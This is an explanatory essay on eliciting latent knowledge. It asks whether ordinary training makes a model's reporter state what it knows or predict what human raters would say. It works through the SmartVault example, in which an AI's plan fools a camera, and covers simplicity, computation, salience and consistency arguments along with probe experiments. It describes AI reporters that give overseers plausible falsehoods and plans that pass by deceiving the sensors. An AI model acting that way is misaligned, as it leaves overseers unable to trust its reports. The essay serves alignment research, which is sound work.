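# Does ordinary training favor truthful reporters over human simulators?

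## Two ways to answer a question, and why training data cannot separate them

A machine learning model that learns to predict some part of the world also learns facts about it, many of which never appear in its output. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information a model uses in its computation, whether or not the model states it. The obvious way to get at this knowledge is to train the model to answer questions, using as labels people's answers to the questions they can judge. But a model can do well at this by learning either to report what it knows or to predict what the people who write the labels would say.

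*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its standard form. It is a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The report uses an imaginary vault as its main example.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond with far too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a *predictor*, a model that has learned how this part of the world works. The predictor takes in the vault camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and it predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge whether samples of predicted footage look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches many action sequences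 for one whose predicted footage gets a high score from that second model.

The footage is the weak point, because a thief could place a screen in front of the lens that shows the diamond safe on its pedestal, and then steal the diamond. The search adds to the problem, because a plan that ends with the camera fooled scores as well as one that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues considered adding cameras that watch one another but were not satisfied, because a clever enough plan might defeat all of them, and the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

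Yet the information the owner needs is already inside the system. The predictor has to take the screen into account to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has taken it. In this sense, it "knows" about the theft. ARC does not formally define knowledge and relies on informal signs: the question concerns something concrete in the world, the model can predict how people use the words involved, and some feature of its computation tracks the fact and improves its predictions. The question "Is the diamond in the room?" easily meets these criteria. ARC sets aside borderline cases, such as whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece.

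A *reporter* answers questions about what the predictor knows. In the SmartVault, it is an added output "head", a second branch of the network that shares the predictor's computation of what is happening but produces answers instead of video. The developers cannot train it on the cases they care about most because nobody can label them reliably. So they let a weak AI run the vault, one whose plans a person can fully follow. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only so clumsily that any viewer notices. The developers train the reporter on these cases and hope it will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

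### The direct translator and the human simulator

To see what such a reporter might learn, ARC assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. This is a graph of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that can be used to infer the unseen variables from the seen ones. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor's net may have no such variable, and might instead have one for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. ARC regards learning to map between two such models of the world as the core difficulty.

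The *direct translator* is a reporter that maps the predictor's knowledge into human terms. In this example it goes through the points in space, finds the one that holds the diamond, and checks which human category that location falls under. The *human simulator* takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted rest of the footage from the predictor. It works out what a human who saw the same evidence would believe, and reports that. Christiano had described much the same pair earlier in 2021, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, as the "intended policy" and the "instrumental policy". The later names remain in use, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) applies them to present-day language models.

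In an easy case, the weak AI is running the vault and a thief carries the diamond out in full view of the camera. Each reporter is then asked whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's net, sees that it is outside the room, and answers no. The human simulator infers from footage of the empty pedestal that a person would think the diamond is gone, and also answers no. Both answers match the human label.

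Now the stronger AI is in charge, and its plan lets the thief put up a screen with a flawless picture of the diamond before taking it. Nothing in the footage or the list of actions would make a person suspicious. Both reporters work exactly as they did before. The direct translator answers no because the diamond is down the street. The human simulator infers that a person who saw the footage would believe the diamond is still on its pedestal, so it answers yes. Their answers differ because a person would now believe something false, which never happened in training. An owner who relied on the human simulator to check plans would again have a system that approves any plan good enough to fool the viewer.

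### Equal loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. Write *x* for a situation together with a question about it, *h*(*x*) for the human's label and *r*(*x*) for the reporter's answer. The training loss over *n* examples is

L(*r*) = (1/*n*) · [ℓ(*r*(*x*₁), *h*(*x*₁)) + … + ℓ(*r*(*x*ₙ), *h*(*x*ₙ))],

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer. If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator both give exactly the answer *h*(*x*) on every training example. Every term in the sum is then the same for both, and so is the total. This holds for any penalty that depends only on the answers, and collecting ten times as many examples of the same kind adds only terms that are again equal. (Labels with errors in them do separate the two, in the simulator's favor, since it reproduces the errors.)

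Which reporter training produces depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to pick one solution over others that fit the data equally well. For example, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie on both the straight line *y* = *x* and the parabola *y* = *x*². At *x* = 2 the line gives 2 and the parabola gives 4, so the prediction depends entirely on which kind of curve the fitting method favors. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. This method also favors some solutions over others. Harris and colleagues point to experiments in which networks fit simpler functions earlier in training. But people disagree about which reporter is the simpler function, so these experiments don't settle which one training would produce.

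ARC tried several datasets meant to separate the direct translator from human simulators. In one, a person operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the footage. The camera might have a hundred software flaws, and the operator might exploit one that the observers did not think to check. A reporter that simulates those observers then gets the question wrong, and the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, also gets it right. It would fail only if the attack relied on something no human understands, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in the camera's transistors, and no human operator can stage an attack like that.

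AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, so the reporter would have to simulate a more knowledgeable human. But the operator would know as much as the predictor only if the assistants could explain everything it has learned with a reasonable amount of work, and some knowledge may take far less work to find by gradient descent than to explain. ARC's most speculative proposal is for people to adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the footage. That model may have no variable for "diamond", in which case people could label only the footage itself.

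Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data alone is not enough, and that some inductive bias, or a regularizer (an extra penalty added to the loss), has to favor the direct translator. ARC rejects a training method if it can describe one plausible world in which the method fails, however unusual that world may be. The equal-loss argument succeeds by that standard, but it does not establish how likely either outcome is. The report says only that it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find.

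### What the reporter is in a language model

In a language model, ARC's predictor corresponds to the *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. *Post-training* then shapes the base model with demonstrations, ratings or rewards. Nobody adds a question-answering head in quite the way ARC described, but two different things can serve as the reporter.

One is the model's own answers after fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, another post from 2021, Christiano proposed a test with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model trained on plenty of English and French. To predict French text well, the model must use grammar, the meanings of words and the writer's tone. Suppose the raters, whose labels or scores are used in training, can check answers about grammar and definitions against books but cannot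 assess tone. Developers fine-tune the model to answer accurately on the subjects the raters can check. The experiment tests whether the model then also reports the information about tone that it uses for prediction, or merely gives answers that sound right to someone who doesn't know French. Unlike the SmartVault's owner, an experimenter can find out by asking bilingual speakers afterwards.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) sets up the same choice with a small model in place of the rater. A large model trained on the small model's labels could learn to copy them, mistakes included, or it could learn from them which of its existing abilities to apply.

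The other kind of reporter is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Suppose a statement produces the activations 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights are 1, 0.5 and −2. The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the cutoff is zero, the probe classifies the statement as true. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers find the weights by fitting the probe to statements with known labels, without changing the language model.

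Probes are ambiguous in the same way as the SmartVault's reporter, though the alternative to the truth is slightly different. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. They note that a probe trained only on Alice's prompts might learn "the correct answer" or "what the model will output", because the two are the same in those prompts.

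Evidence about one kind of reporter may not apply to the other. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations can extract the truth, but not that the model uses this information when it answers, or that post-training on human labels would lead the model to state it. If a fine-tuned model gives false answers, a probe might still recover the truth. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports cases in which probes were more accurate on some questions and the model's own answers were more accurate on others.

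### Two scores

Most experiments on this question report results in one of two measures. *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

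AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a misplaced cutoff does not affect it. If the cutoff in this example were 0.1, the probe would classify all four statements as true and be right half the time, but its AUROC would still be 0.75. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a similar case in a small model. The model answered yes to all 1,200 logic questions and was wrong on half of them, while a probe on its activations reached 0.96. Most of the gap came from a badly placed threshold for saying yes.

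An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the ranking is reversed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and give a rival the opposite value. With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true one, so a probe's AUROCs against the two answers add up to 1. Two of Jayabahu's probes were perfect on fresh cases with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 against the truth on the same cases with rivals. The probe that scored 0.080 therefore scores 0.920 against the prescribed answer, and no test on allies could have revealed the difference between the probes.

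*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between a weak baseline and a strong ceiling that a method closes. Burns and colleagues introduced it to compare a small supervisor, a large model that learns from the supervisor's labels, and the same large model when it learns from correct labels. A large model that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels has a PGR of 1. Mallen and colleagues adapted the measure to probes:

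PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Their floor is a probe fitted to Bob's false answers, which averaged an AUROC of 0.53 on hard questions, and their ceiling is a probe fitted to the truth in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. A probe that scored 0.70 would recover 0.17 of the 0.34 gap, for a PGR of 0.5. PGR becomes erratic when the floor and ceiling are close. On one of their datasets they were 0.89 and 0.93, so a change of 0.02 in a probe's AUROC would change its PGR by 0.5.

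## The case that training finds the direct translator

With error-free labels the two reporters have equal loss, so the outcome depends on what else training favors. Many machine learning researchers expect training to favor the direct translator. Christiano described their hope in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, using the example of an AI trained to make money and answer questions. Suppose the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, and it expects the merger because the companies' executives have been in talks for a month. The developer wants to hear about both the expected merger and the talks. These researchers hope honest answering is "a natural thing for our AI to learn", since there may be a simple way to translate from the AI's model of the world into ordinary language. Gradient descent could then learn the translation from easy questions, and the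 same translation would work on hard ones.

After seven years of talking about alignment with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that "a large fraction of optimists" expected smart enough models to learn the direct translator under some training strategy. This is one person's impression, and the strategy could be something other than plain training on human labels. Christiano had mostly avoided the plain method because he feared it would produce the human simulator.

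Later that year, Christiano and colleagues called the hope "prima facie plausible", because the predictor has to understand a situation before it can predict what happens next. They also noted that some optimists think honest reporting will come easily even for arbitrarily intelligent systems, while others think people can get by with weaker systems, whose work they can check, until those systems help solve the problem. Only the first view depends on training favoring the direct translator. Much of the detailed case for that view comes from ARC, which wrote out the arguments to look for flaws in them.

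### Simplicity

The direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the human simulator has to specify the concepts and all the relations among them, because it reaches its answers by reasoning as the human would.

One way to compare them is by description length, the number of bits in the shortest full description of something. The cost of accounting for a set of labels is then the length of the reporter plus the length of a list of corrections, one for each label the reporter gets wrong. If the labels contain no errors, neither reporter needs any corrections. Both use the same predictor, so its cost cancels out too. What remains is

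D(translator) = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₖ

D(simulator) = *m* + *i* + *v*,

where *t*ⱼ is the number of bits it takes to say how concept *j* appears in the predictor, *m* is the length of the human's whole model of the world, *i* is the length of the procedure for drawing inferences from it, and *v* is the cost of extracting the footage from the predictor. The simplicity argument is that the first total is smaller.

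As a made-up example, suppose the human model has 100 concepts. If locating each one in the predictor takes 20 bits, the translator needs 2,000 bits. If describing how each concept depends on the others takes 50 bits, and inference and footage add 400 in total, the simulator needs 5,400. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, the translator would be 2³⁴⁰⁰ times as likely. The gap is proportionally wider for a reporter that answers only one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator then needs only one concept, or 20 bits, while the simulator still needs most of the human model, since a person would draw on everything they know about thieves and cameras.

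Christiano and colleagues compare the direct translator and the human simulator in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans in the example see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the counts with a few kinds of object. One kind, D, adds five to the count and moves diagonally. To answer a question about a D, the direct translator looks up its cell pattern and adds up the probability of every history that has this pattern in the right place at the right time. The pattern is a glider, five live cells in a three-by-three square, so nine bits are enough to record one phase of its movement. The human simulator needs the humans' whole theory of objects, including how each kind moves, what collisions do, and how often an "active" region emits a D (on 2% of steps) or becomes stable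 (on 10%). If the patterns are large enough, the direct translator can need more information than the human simulator.

The argument needs a link between short descriptions and the solutions that training finds, because gradient descent does not directly minimize description length. ARC's candidates include early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted everything it could, and weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. With a penalty, training minimizes L(*r*) + λ·C(*r*), where C measures the reporter's complexity and λ sets how heavily it is penalized. Since L is the same for both reporters, the one with the lower C has the lower total. But C might be, for example, the sum of the squared parameters, and a reporter with a short description can have large parameters.

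There is some evidence on this link, and it is not encouraging. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on 5,000 math problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. These scores fell below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter.

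This looks like a preference for short descriptions, since a consistent rule has a short description and random errors do not, but another of Krestnikov's tests did not support that explanation. It used a false rule that stored a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. A longer table should have made the correct solution more common. Instead, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time with one constant and 51.3% with 64. The experiment shows that a difference in description length can fail to affect what a network learns. It does not directly test the choice between the two reporters, because these models saw contradictory answers in training, whereas the reporters agree on every training example.

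### Computation

The direct translator may also need less computation, because it looks up results the predictor has already produced. The human simulator has to infer what caused the footage, even to answer one simple question. If the human's model is a Bayes net with 20 hidden yes-or-no variables, a method that checks every combination has to go through 2²⁰, or about a million, and each additional variable doubles that number. Better methods avoid most of this work in many cases, but no known method is fast on every Bayes net.

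The translator could save more computation as AI systems improve, because larger predictors do more inference that it can reuse. Whether this matters in training depends on the examples. A person who watches a thief walk out with the diamond hardly has to think, so simulating that person may take very little computation. Neither reporter could decode an encrypted message. The translator has an advantage in cases between these, where the inference is hard but people still get the label right. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset with enough of these cases, and found this approach more hopeful than penalizing complexity.

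They also noticed that the direct translator can sometimes answer earlier than the human simulator. Suppose the thief's fake screen rips some time after the theft. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer no as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. The simulator needs the rest of the footage, because the rip changes what a person would believe. A penalty on all the computation behind an answer, including the predictor's, would therefore tend to favor the translator, except where it becomes clear what a person will believe before it becomes clear what happened.

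Ordinary training includes no such penalty. But a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, and a reporter inside it can use only the layers left after the predictor has produced the information the reporter uses. This limits the reporter's computation, though only loosely in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

### Salience

Both arguments so far depend on how easily a reporter can find the relevant facts in the predictor. In 2022 Collin Burns, first author on the weak-to-strong experiments, gave a reason to expect language models to represent truth itself in an accessible form. Networks learn features that help with their task, such as edges for image models and sentiment for language models. Truth should be useful for predicting text in the same way, because text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate.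 Networks also often represent a feature as a direction in activation space, which a linear probe can read.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) calculates how much a model gains by tracking truth. Each training text contains two statements that each pair a subject with an attribute, such as France's capital with Paris. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random picks from a list of *A* attributes. A model that has memorized the facts can check the first statement and infer which kind of text it is reading.

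If the model makes this inference, the second attribute costs it nothing in a true text and log₂ *A* bits in a false one, for an average loss of (1−ρ) log₂ *A*. A model that does not make the inference has to hedge every time. It puts a probability of about ρ on the correct attribute and (1−ρ)/*A* on each of the others. When *A* is large, its average loss is

ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1−ρ) log₂(*A*/(1−ρ)) = (1−ρ) log₂ *A* + H₂(ρ),

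where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ). So tracking truth saves H₂(ρ) bits. That is a full bit if half the texts are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even the smallest of these savings, with 99% true texts, was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to track truth. It memorized the facts within 1,000 batches. After about 7,500 batches, its activations abruptly began to separate true texts from false ones, and it became less confident of the memorized attribute in false texts. The separation never appeared when every training text was true. False statements also cluster to some extent in real text. In a collection of news articles, two events from one article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. When two false sentences preceded a statement, Meta's Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending a probability 4.55 times lower than when two true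 sentences did.

In this experiment, though, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. A model that tracked what people usually write would save as many bits. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore give good reason to expect a prominent feature that resembles truth, but no reason to expect it to differ from common belief where common belief is wrong.

Burns saw this difficulty. He guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like what a person would call true, and predicted that a model with superhuman knowledge would also represent what is actually true. If a prompt lists very hard questions with correct answers that the model knows and no human does, a good text predictor should continue with more correct answers. Representing whether a statement is true according to the model's own knowledge helps it do this. Burns gave his prediction about a 75–80%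 chance of being right, allowing for some adjustment to the model's prompt or training.

That would leave the problem of telling truth apart from other features that behave like it. A capable model could work out what Bill Gates would think of any statement, but doing so would rarely help it predict text. Burns therefore expected a model to keep track of only a few truth-like features, including whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it. Picking one of *N* features takes log₂ *N* bits of information, so one bit is enough for two features and three bits for eight. Burns expected to need between one and three bits, and thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 features, would not be much worse. The bits could come from questions that only the model can answer. On those questions, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50–50, while a feature for the model's own belief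 should give a confident answer.

The few-features argument makes the problem smaller, but it also weakens the simplicity argument. If the predictor already represents what a person would say, the human simulator doesn't have to describe a human from scratch, so it takes a few bits to specify, just like the direct translator. The two can't be distinguished using error-free labels. Burns thought a search for truth-like features could well find human opinion by default, but he was optimistic that this would take little to correct.

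Burns had recently developed a way to find such features without labels, and later work has taken this approach further. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe a label-free method that did about as well as training on human labels at recognizing common misconceptions, checking math solutions and judging which responses are helpful. They also used it to train a chat assistant that outperformed one trained similarly with human supervision. Pretrained models evidently need very little information to apply abilities they already have. But people can label all of these tasks well, so the results do not show which feature the method would find where people are wrong.

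### Consistency

A human simulator treats each situation separately and gives whatever answer a person would find convincing. This is harder to do undetected if the developer compares its answers with one another.

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano suggested adding checks of this kind to the proposed test with French text. Raters who cannot assess tone still know what an answer about tone should look like. If a model is asked whether a writer is angry or sad and replies with the dictionary meaning of *en colère*, they can see that it hasn't answered the question. They can also check whether the claimed tone fits the literal meaning, or ask about the same construction in several sentences. Training against bad answers leaves models that tell the truth and models that bluff convincingly. Since the model already has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions,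 telling the truth about tone as well may be the easiest thing to learn. Christiano expected the experiment to fail without such checks, and gave a strong positive result roughly even odds.

A numerical example from Christiano and colleagues shows how a comparison can expose a simulator whose individual answers all look reasonable. Suppose a series of innocent-looking actions, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, can corrupt the vault's camera. After these actions, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and, independently, a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. A person unaware of the memory trick would give each explanation a 1% chance.

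When the diamond looks safe, this person considers tampering and a successful defense equally likely, and rarely thinks both happened. Over many cases, the human simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time, a successful defense about 25%, and both less than 1%. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defense 1%, and both about 0.5%, as independence implies (0.49 × 0.01). The simulator's answers make it look as if tampering prevents the vault from stopping the thief, and a developer could penalize that pattern without knowing what happened in any particular case.

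To avoid the penalty for inconsistency, a simulator would have to adjust each answer to fit the answers it would give elsewhere. A thousand situations contain 499,500 pairs, and the simulator may have no information about which ones the developer will compare. The direct translator needs no such adjustment, because all its answers come from the same model of the world. A simulator might still manage to look consistent with little computation, but its task is now harder than predicting one person's opinion of one video.

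The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Several of those described in its *ELK prize results* also compare answers across situations. In one, a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera, taking half as long on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator's switch from "stolen" to "safe". A developer could penalize such jumps between nearly identical situations. Another proposal rewards a reporter if its answers help a second AI work out the predictor's internal state. The human simulator gives identical answers for situations with identical footage, so its answers should be less informative. ARC found a counterexample to every proposal, but gave prizes to those whose counterexamples needed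 further pessimistic assumptions.

None of these comparisons happens when a developer trains a model on separate questions and answers. The consistency argument therefore gives more reason to think that changing the training would help than that ordinary training already works.

### What each argument predicts

All four arguments predict that a model will sometimes contradict its raters on questions where it knows better. They differ about when.

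If the simplicity argument is right, training should find the direct translator most often on narrow questions about things the model represents directly, and least often where a human concept corresponds to something complicated inside the model. Models should also be less likely to copy raters' errors when those errors follow a complicated rule than when they follow a simple one. Krestnikov's experiment with longer and longer false rules counts against a general preference of this kind.

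If the computation argument is right, truthful answers should be more common when the raters had to think hard to reach their labels. The truthful reporter's advantage should shrink when the model has plenty of room to reason before it answers.

If truth is salient, a linear probe should find it from a few labels and work on new subjects. A strong model trained on a weak model's labels should recover much of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own full ability. The probe should also stay accurate on questions that people commonly get wrong, which is a harder test because a feature for popular belief would pass the others but fail this one.

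If the consistency argument is right, a model trained with consistency checks should give more accurate answers on subjects the raters cannot assess than a model trained on the same labels without the checks. If the checks make its answers more plausible but no more accurate, the model has learned to make false answers convincing.

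## The case that training finds the human simulator

People write the training labels, so the rule that best predicts the labels is one that predicts what people will say. Christiano and colleagues grant that, in this sense, the human simulator is the correct way to produce the labels. The direct translator matches them only where people are right. On this view, training can work as designed and still produce a reporter that tells people what they already think.

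Christiano gave two reasons to expect training to find the human simulator in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post from earlier in 2021. People make predictable mistakes, which only the simulator reproduces, and a model that already predicts people can reuse those computations to answer questions. The ARC report then described cases in which training could favor the simulator without either advantage.

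### Errors in the labels

The arguments for the translator mostly assume error-free labels. As an illustration of what happens without that assumption, take 10,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 2% are wrong in a predictable way. Perhaps the raters say the diamond is there whenever a certain reflection covers the pedestal. A simulator that models the raters well enough predicts every label, including the 200 wrong ones. A translator that treats the errors as noise can do no better than to put a probability of 98% on each of its answers. A label that agrees with it then costs log₂(1/0.98), or about 0.029 bits, and a label that disagrees costs log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.64 bits. The average is

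0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.141 bits per label,

which comes to about 1,400 bits for the whole dataset. If description length decides the rest, the simulator wins as long as its description is less than about 1,400 bits longer than the translator's. With 0.1% errors the threshold is about 114 bits, and with a single wrong label in 10,000 it is about 15.

The threshold grows with the number of labels, while the difference in description length stays fixed. In the earlier made-up example with 100 concepts, the simulator needed 3,400 more bits than the translator. The simulator would overtake the translator at about 24,000 labels if 2% of them were wrong, and at about 300,000 if 0.1% were wrong. Christiano therefore wrote that a developer who keeps collecting labels, and sometimes makes mistakes without correcting for them, will end up with the simulator "no matter how good our inductive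 bias is".

Training on free-text answers also rewards modeling the rater. Many sentences can answer a question correctly, and a model that imitates people has to pick the one the rater would have written. A commenter on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that this takes a fairly good understanding of how the rater thinks. Christiano agreed that the developer would have to do something clever to make honest answering the best policy.

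One reply is that many errors don't favor the simulator. If a rater's finger slips at random, neither reporter can predict the label, so both incur the same loss. Christiano also describes a rater who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind something. That label pushes training toward the simulator only if the model represents both the hidden chair and the reason the rater missed it. A reporter can also fit people's errors without simulating people in general. A translator with one added rule, "say yes when the reflection covers the pedestal", saves the same 1,400 bits minus the length of the rule, and it stays truthful about everything else. Simulation has the largest advantage when the errors are varied and all follow from how people think.

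Developers can also change how they use the labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two answers and penalizing one only if a person is confident that it is worse. An honest answer is then penalized only when people are confidently wrong, which an AI critic could make rarer by pointing out possible mistakes. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, but if it takes a billion, the rate has to be around 10⁻⁹. Developers might still find the few labels that most influence the result and recheck only those. A reporter that learns faster by sharing parameters with the predictor may also find it easier to imitate people.

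Christiano and colleagues considered label errors the easier problem. They thought a method that reliably found the translator with perfect labels should also tolerate a few mistakes. But most remedies for label errors require more care than ordinary training, which treats the labels as correct. The argument from errors is therefore strong wherever raters make mistakes that the model can predict, and experiments with weak supervisors test how readily models copy those mistakes.

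### Reusing a model of people

A model that predicts a world with people in it has to predict what those people do. Christiano imagines a model that has seen several days of video and must answer questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. If its model of the world is good enough, it also includes a lot of information about how people produce the training labels. The human simulator then only has to report something the model can already predict, which is the answer that will go into the training set. The truthful reporter needs rules for translating between the model's internal terms and natural language. Written out naively, those rules would contain the whole meaning of the language.

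Christiano illustrated this with numbers in which the world model takes a trillion bits, the honest reporter another 10,000 and the simulator only another 1,000. Under the same prior as before, the simulator is 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. The simplicity argument gave the opposite result because it counted a complete model of a person as part of the simulator's length, whereas here the simulator can reuse the model already in the predictor. The ARC report calls such reuse "almost inevitable" if the predictor and reporter learn together. In a language model they are parts of one network, which has learned to predict human writing.

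Christiano's proposed remedy uses the fact that a model with an honest reporter contains two descriptions of how to use language, one in its translation rules and one in its model of the people who speak it. He would first train two output heads, one honest and one that predicts people, along with half of the world model, which takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000. The remaining half includes how people answer questions, and training would be limited to versions of it in which the two heads agree on the training questions. If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people uses language correctly, requiring agreement reduces the total by 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone.

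At best this removes the simulator's advantage. To give the translator an advantage, Christiano proposed adding questions that a simple labeling process gets wrong and a more elaborate one corrects, relying on what he called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with him, identified numerous problems with the proposal and patched some of them. The proposal also replaces ordinary training with something else, which amounts to conceding that ordinary training doesn't favor the translator.

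A better reply is that the predictor may also represent the truth in an accessible form already, so that neither reporter has to build much. *What Values May an AI Learn?* (Skade, 2026) argues that training would still favor the simulator. Skade imagines a chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes a text, a model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic reads the model's internal state to predict the reward a person will give. To favor honest texts, the critic needs the text to be compared with what the model represents as true. The model probably makes that comparison already, because it helps to predict the response. But the model also represents what the user believes, and probably compares the text with that too.

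"Say what the user believes" is therefore about as simple as honesty, and it predicts reward better. When the user doesn't notice a falsehood from the chatbot, a critic that favors honesty predicts a low reward but the actual reward is high, so training weakens its preference for honesty. The same happens when the user wrongly marks down a true answer. Skade expects honesty either to lose out in this way or never to develop.

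This version combines Christiano's two reasons and needs very few labeling errors. If choosing between two features takes only the one to three bits that Burns expected, the 15 bits from a single predictable error in 10,000 labels are more than enough. Without any errors, it gives no reason to prefer either comparison. Skade also warns that what a critic learns may be much messier. Current language models have no separate critic that starts from nothing. They begin by learning from human text, which Skade thinks probably contributes a lot to why they are mostly nice.

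### When the predictor is very large

Suppose now that the labels are perfect and the reporter has to build its own model of people. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, also from 2021, Christiano argued that the simulator might still be simpler. Let *P* be a person's beliefs about how likely each course of events *s* is, and let *O*(*s*) be the footage that *s* would produce. The AI has its own versions, *P*′, *s*′ and *O*′. Given a question *q* and footage *ω*, the two reporters compute

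simulator: Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

translator: Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = *ω*))).

The simulator computes which events a person would infer from the footage. The translator takes the events the AI infers and uses a map *c* to restate them in human terms. Both need the rule Answer, which turns beliefs into words. The simulator must also specify *P* and *O*, and the translator *c*.

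Christiano expected *c* to be longer because people may learn roughly the simplest model that predicts what they see, and nothing comparable keeps *c* short. But he added that the argument "just doesn't feel that solid". The AI's model and *c* together mostly determine the human's model, so describing *c* might save most of the bits needed to describe people, and at least as many bits as *c* itself takes.

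The ARC report turns this into a counterexample to any penalty on complexity. The human's model has a fixed size, and so does the simulator, but the translator gets longer as the predictor's terms move further from human ones. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. A predictor that models the room as rigid bodies needs a fairly short translation, one that models it as molecules needs a longer one, and one that models it as atoms or fields needs a longer one still. In the example with 100 concepts, the translator loses its advantage once the average concept takes more than 54 bits to locate instead of 20. Asking about only one concept does not remove the problem, because its translation can also grow without any obvious limit.

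The Game of Life example works the same way. The translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in each pattern, while the human theory of how objects behave grows more slowly.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They find it more telling that the inner workings of networks already looked complex in 2021, so translation from them may be complex too. But if a concept such as truth turns out to lie along a single direction in a model's activations, its translation is short however large the model is.

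Another reply is to train the reporter alongside the predictor. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's prize results was to train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter. For the first and simplest predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer. If each later predictor differs only a little from the one before, updating the translator should be easier than switching to a simulator. ARC notes that this resembles a common view among machine learning researchers that a system that becomes honest early in training will stay honest.

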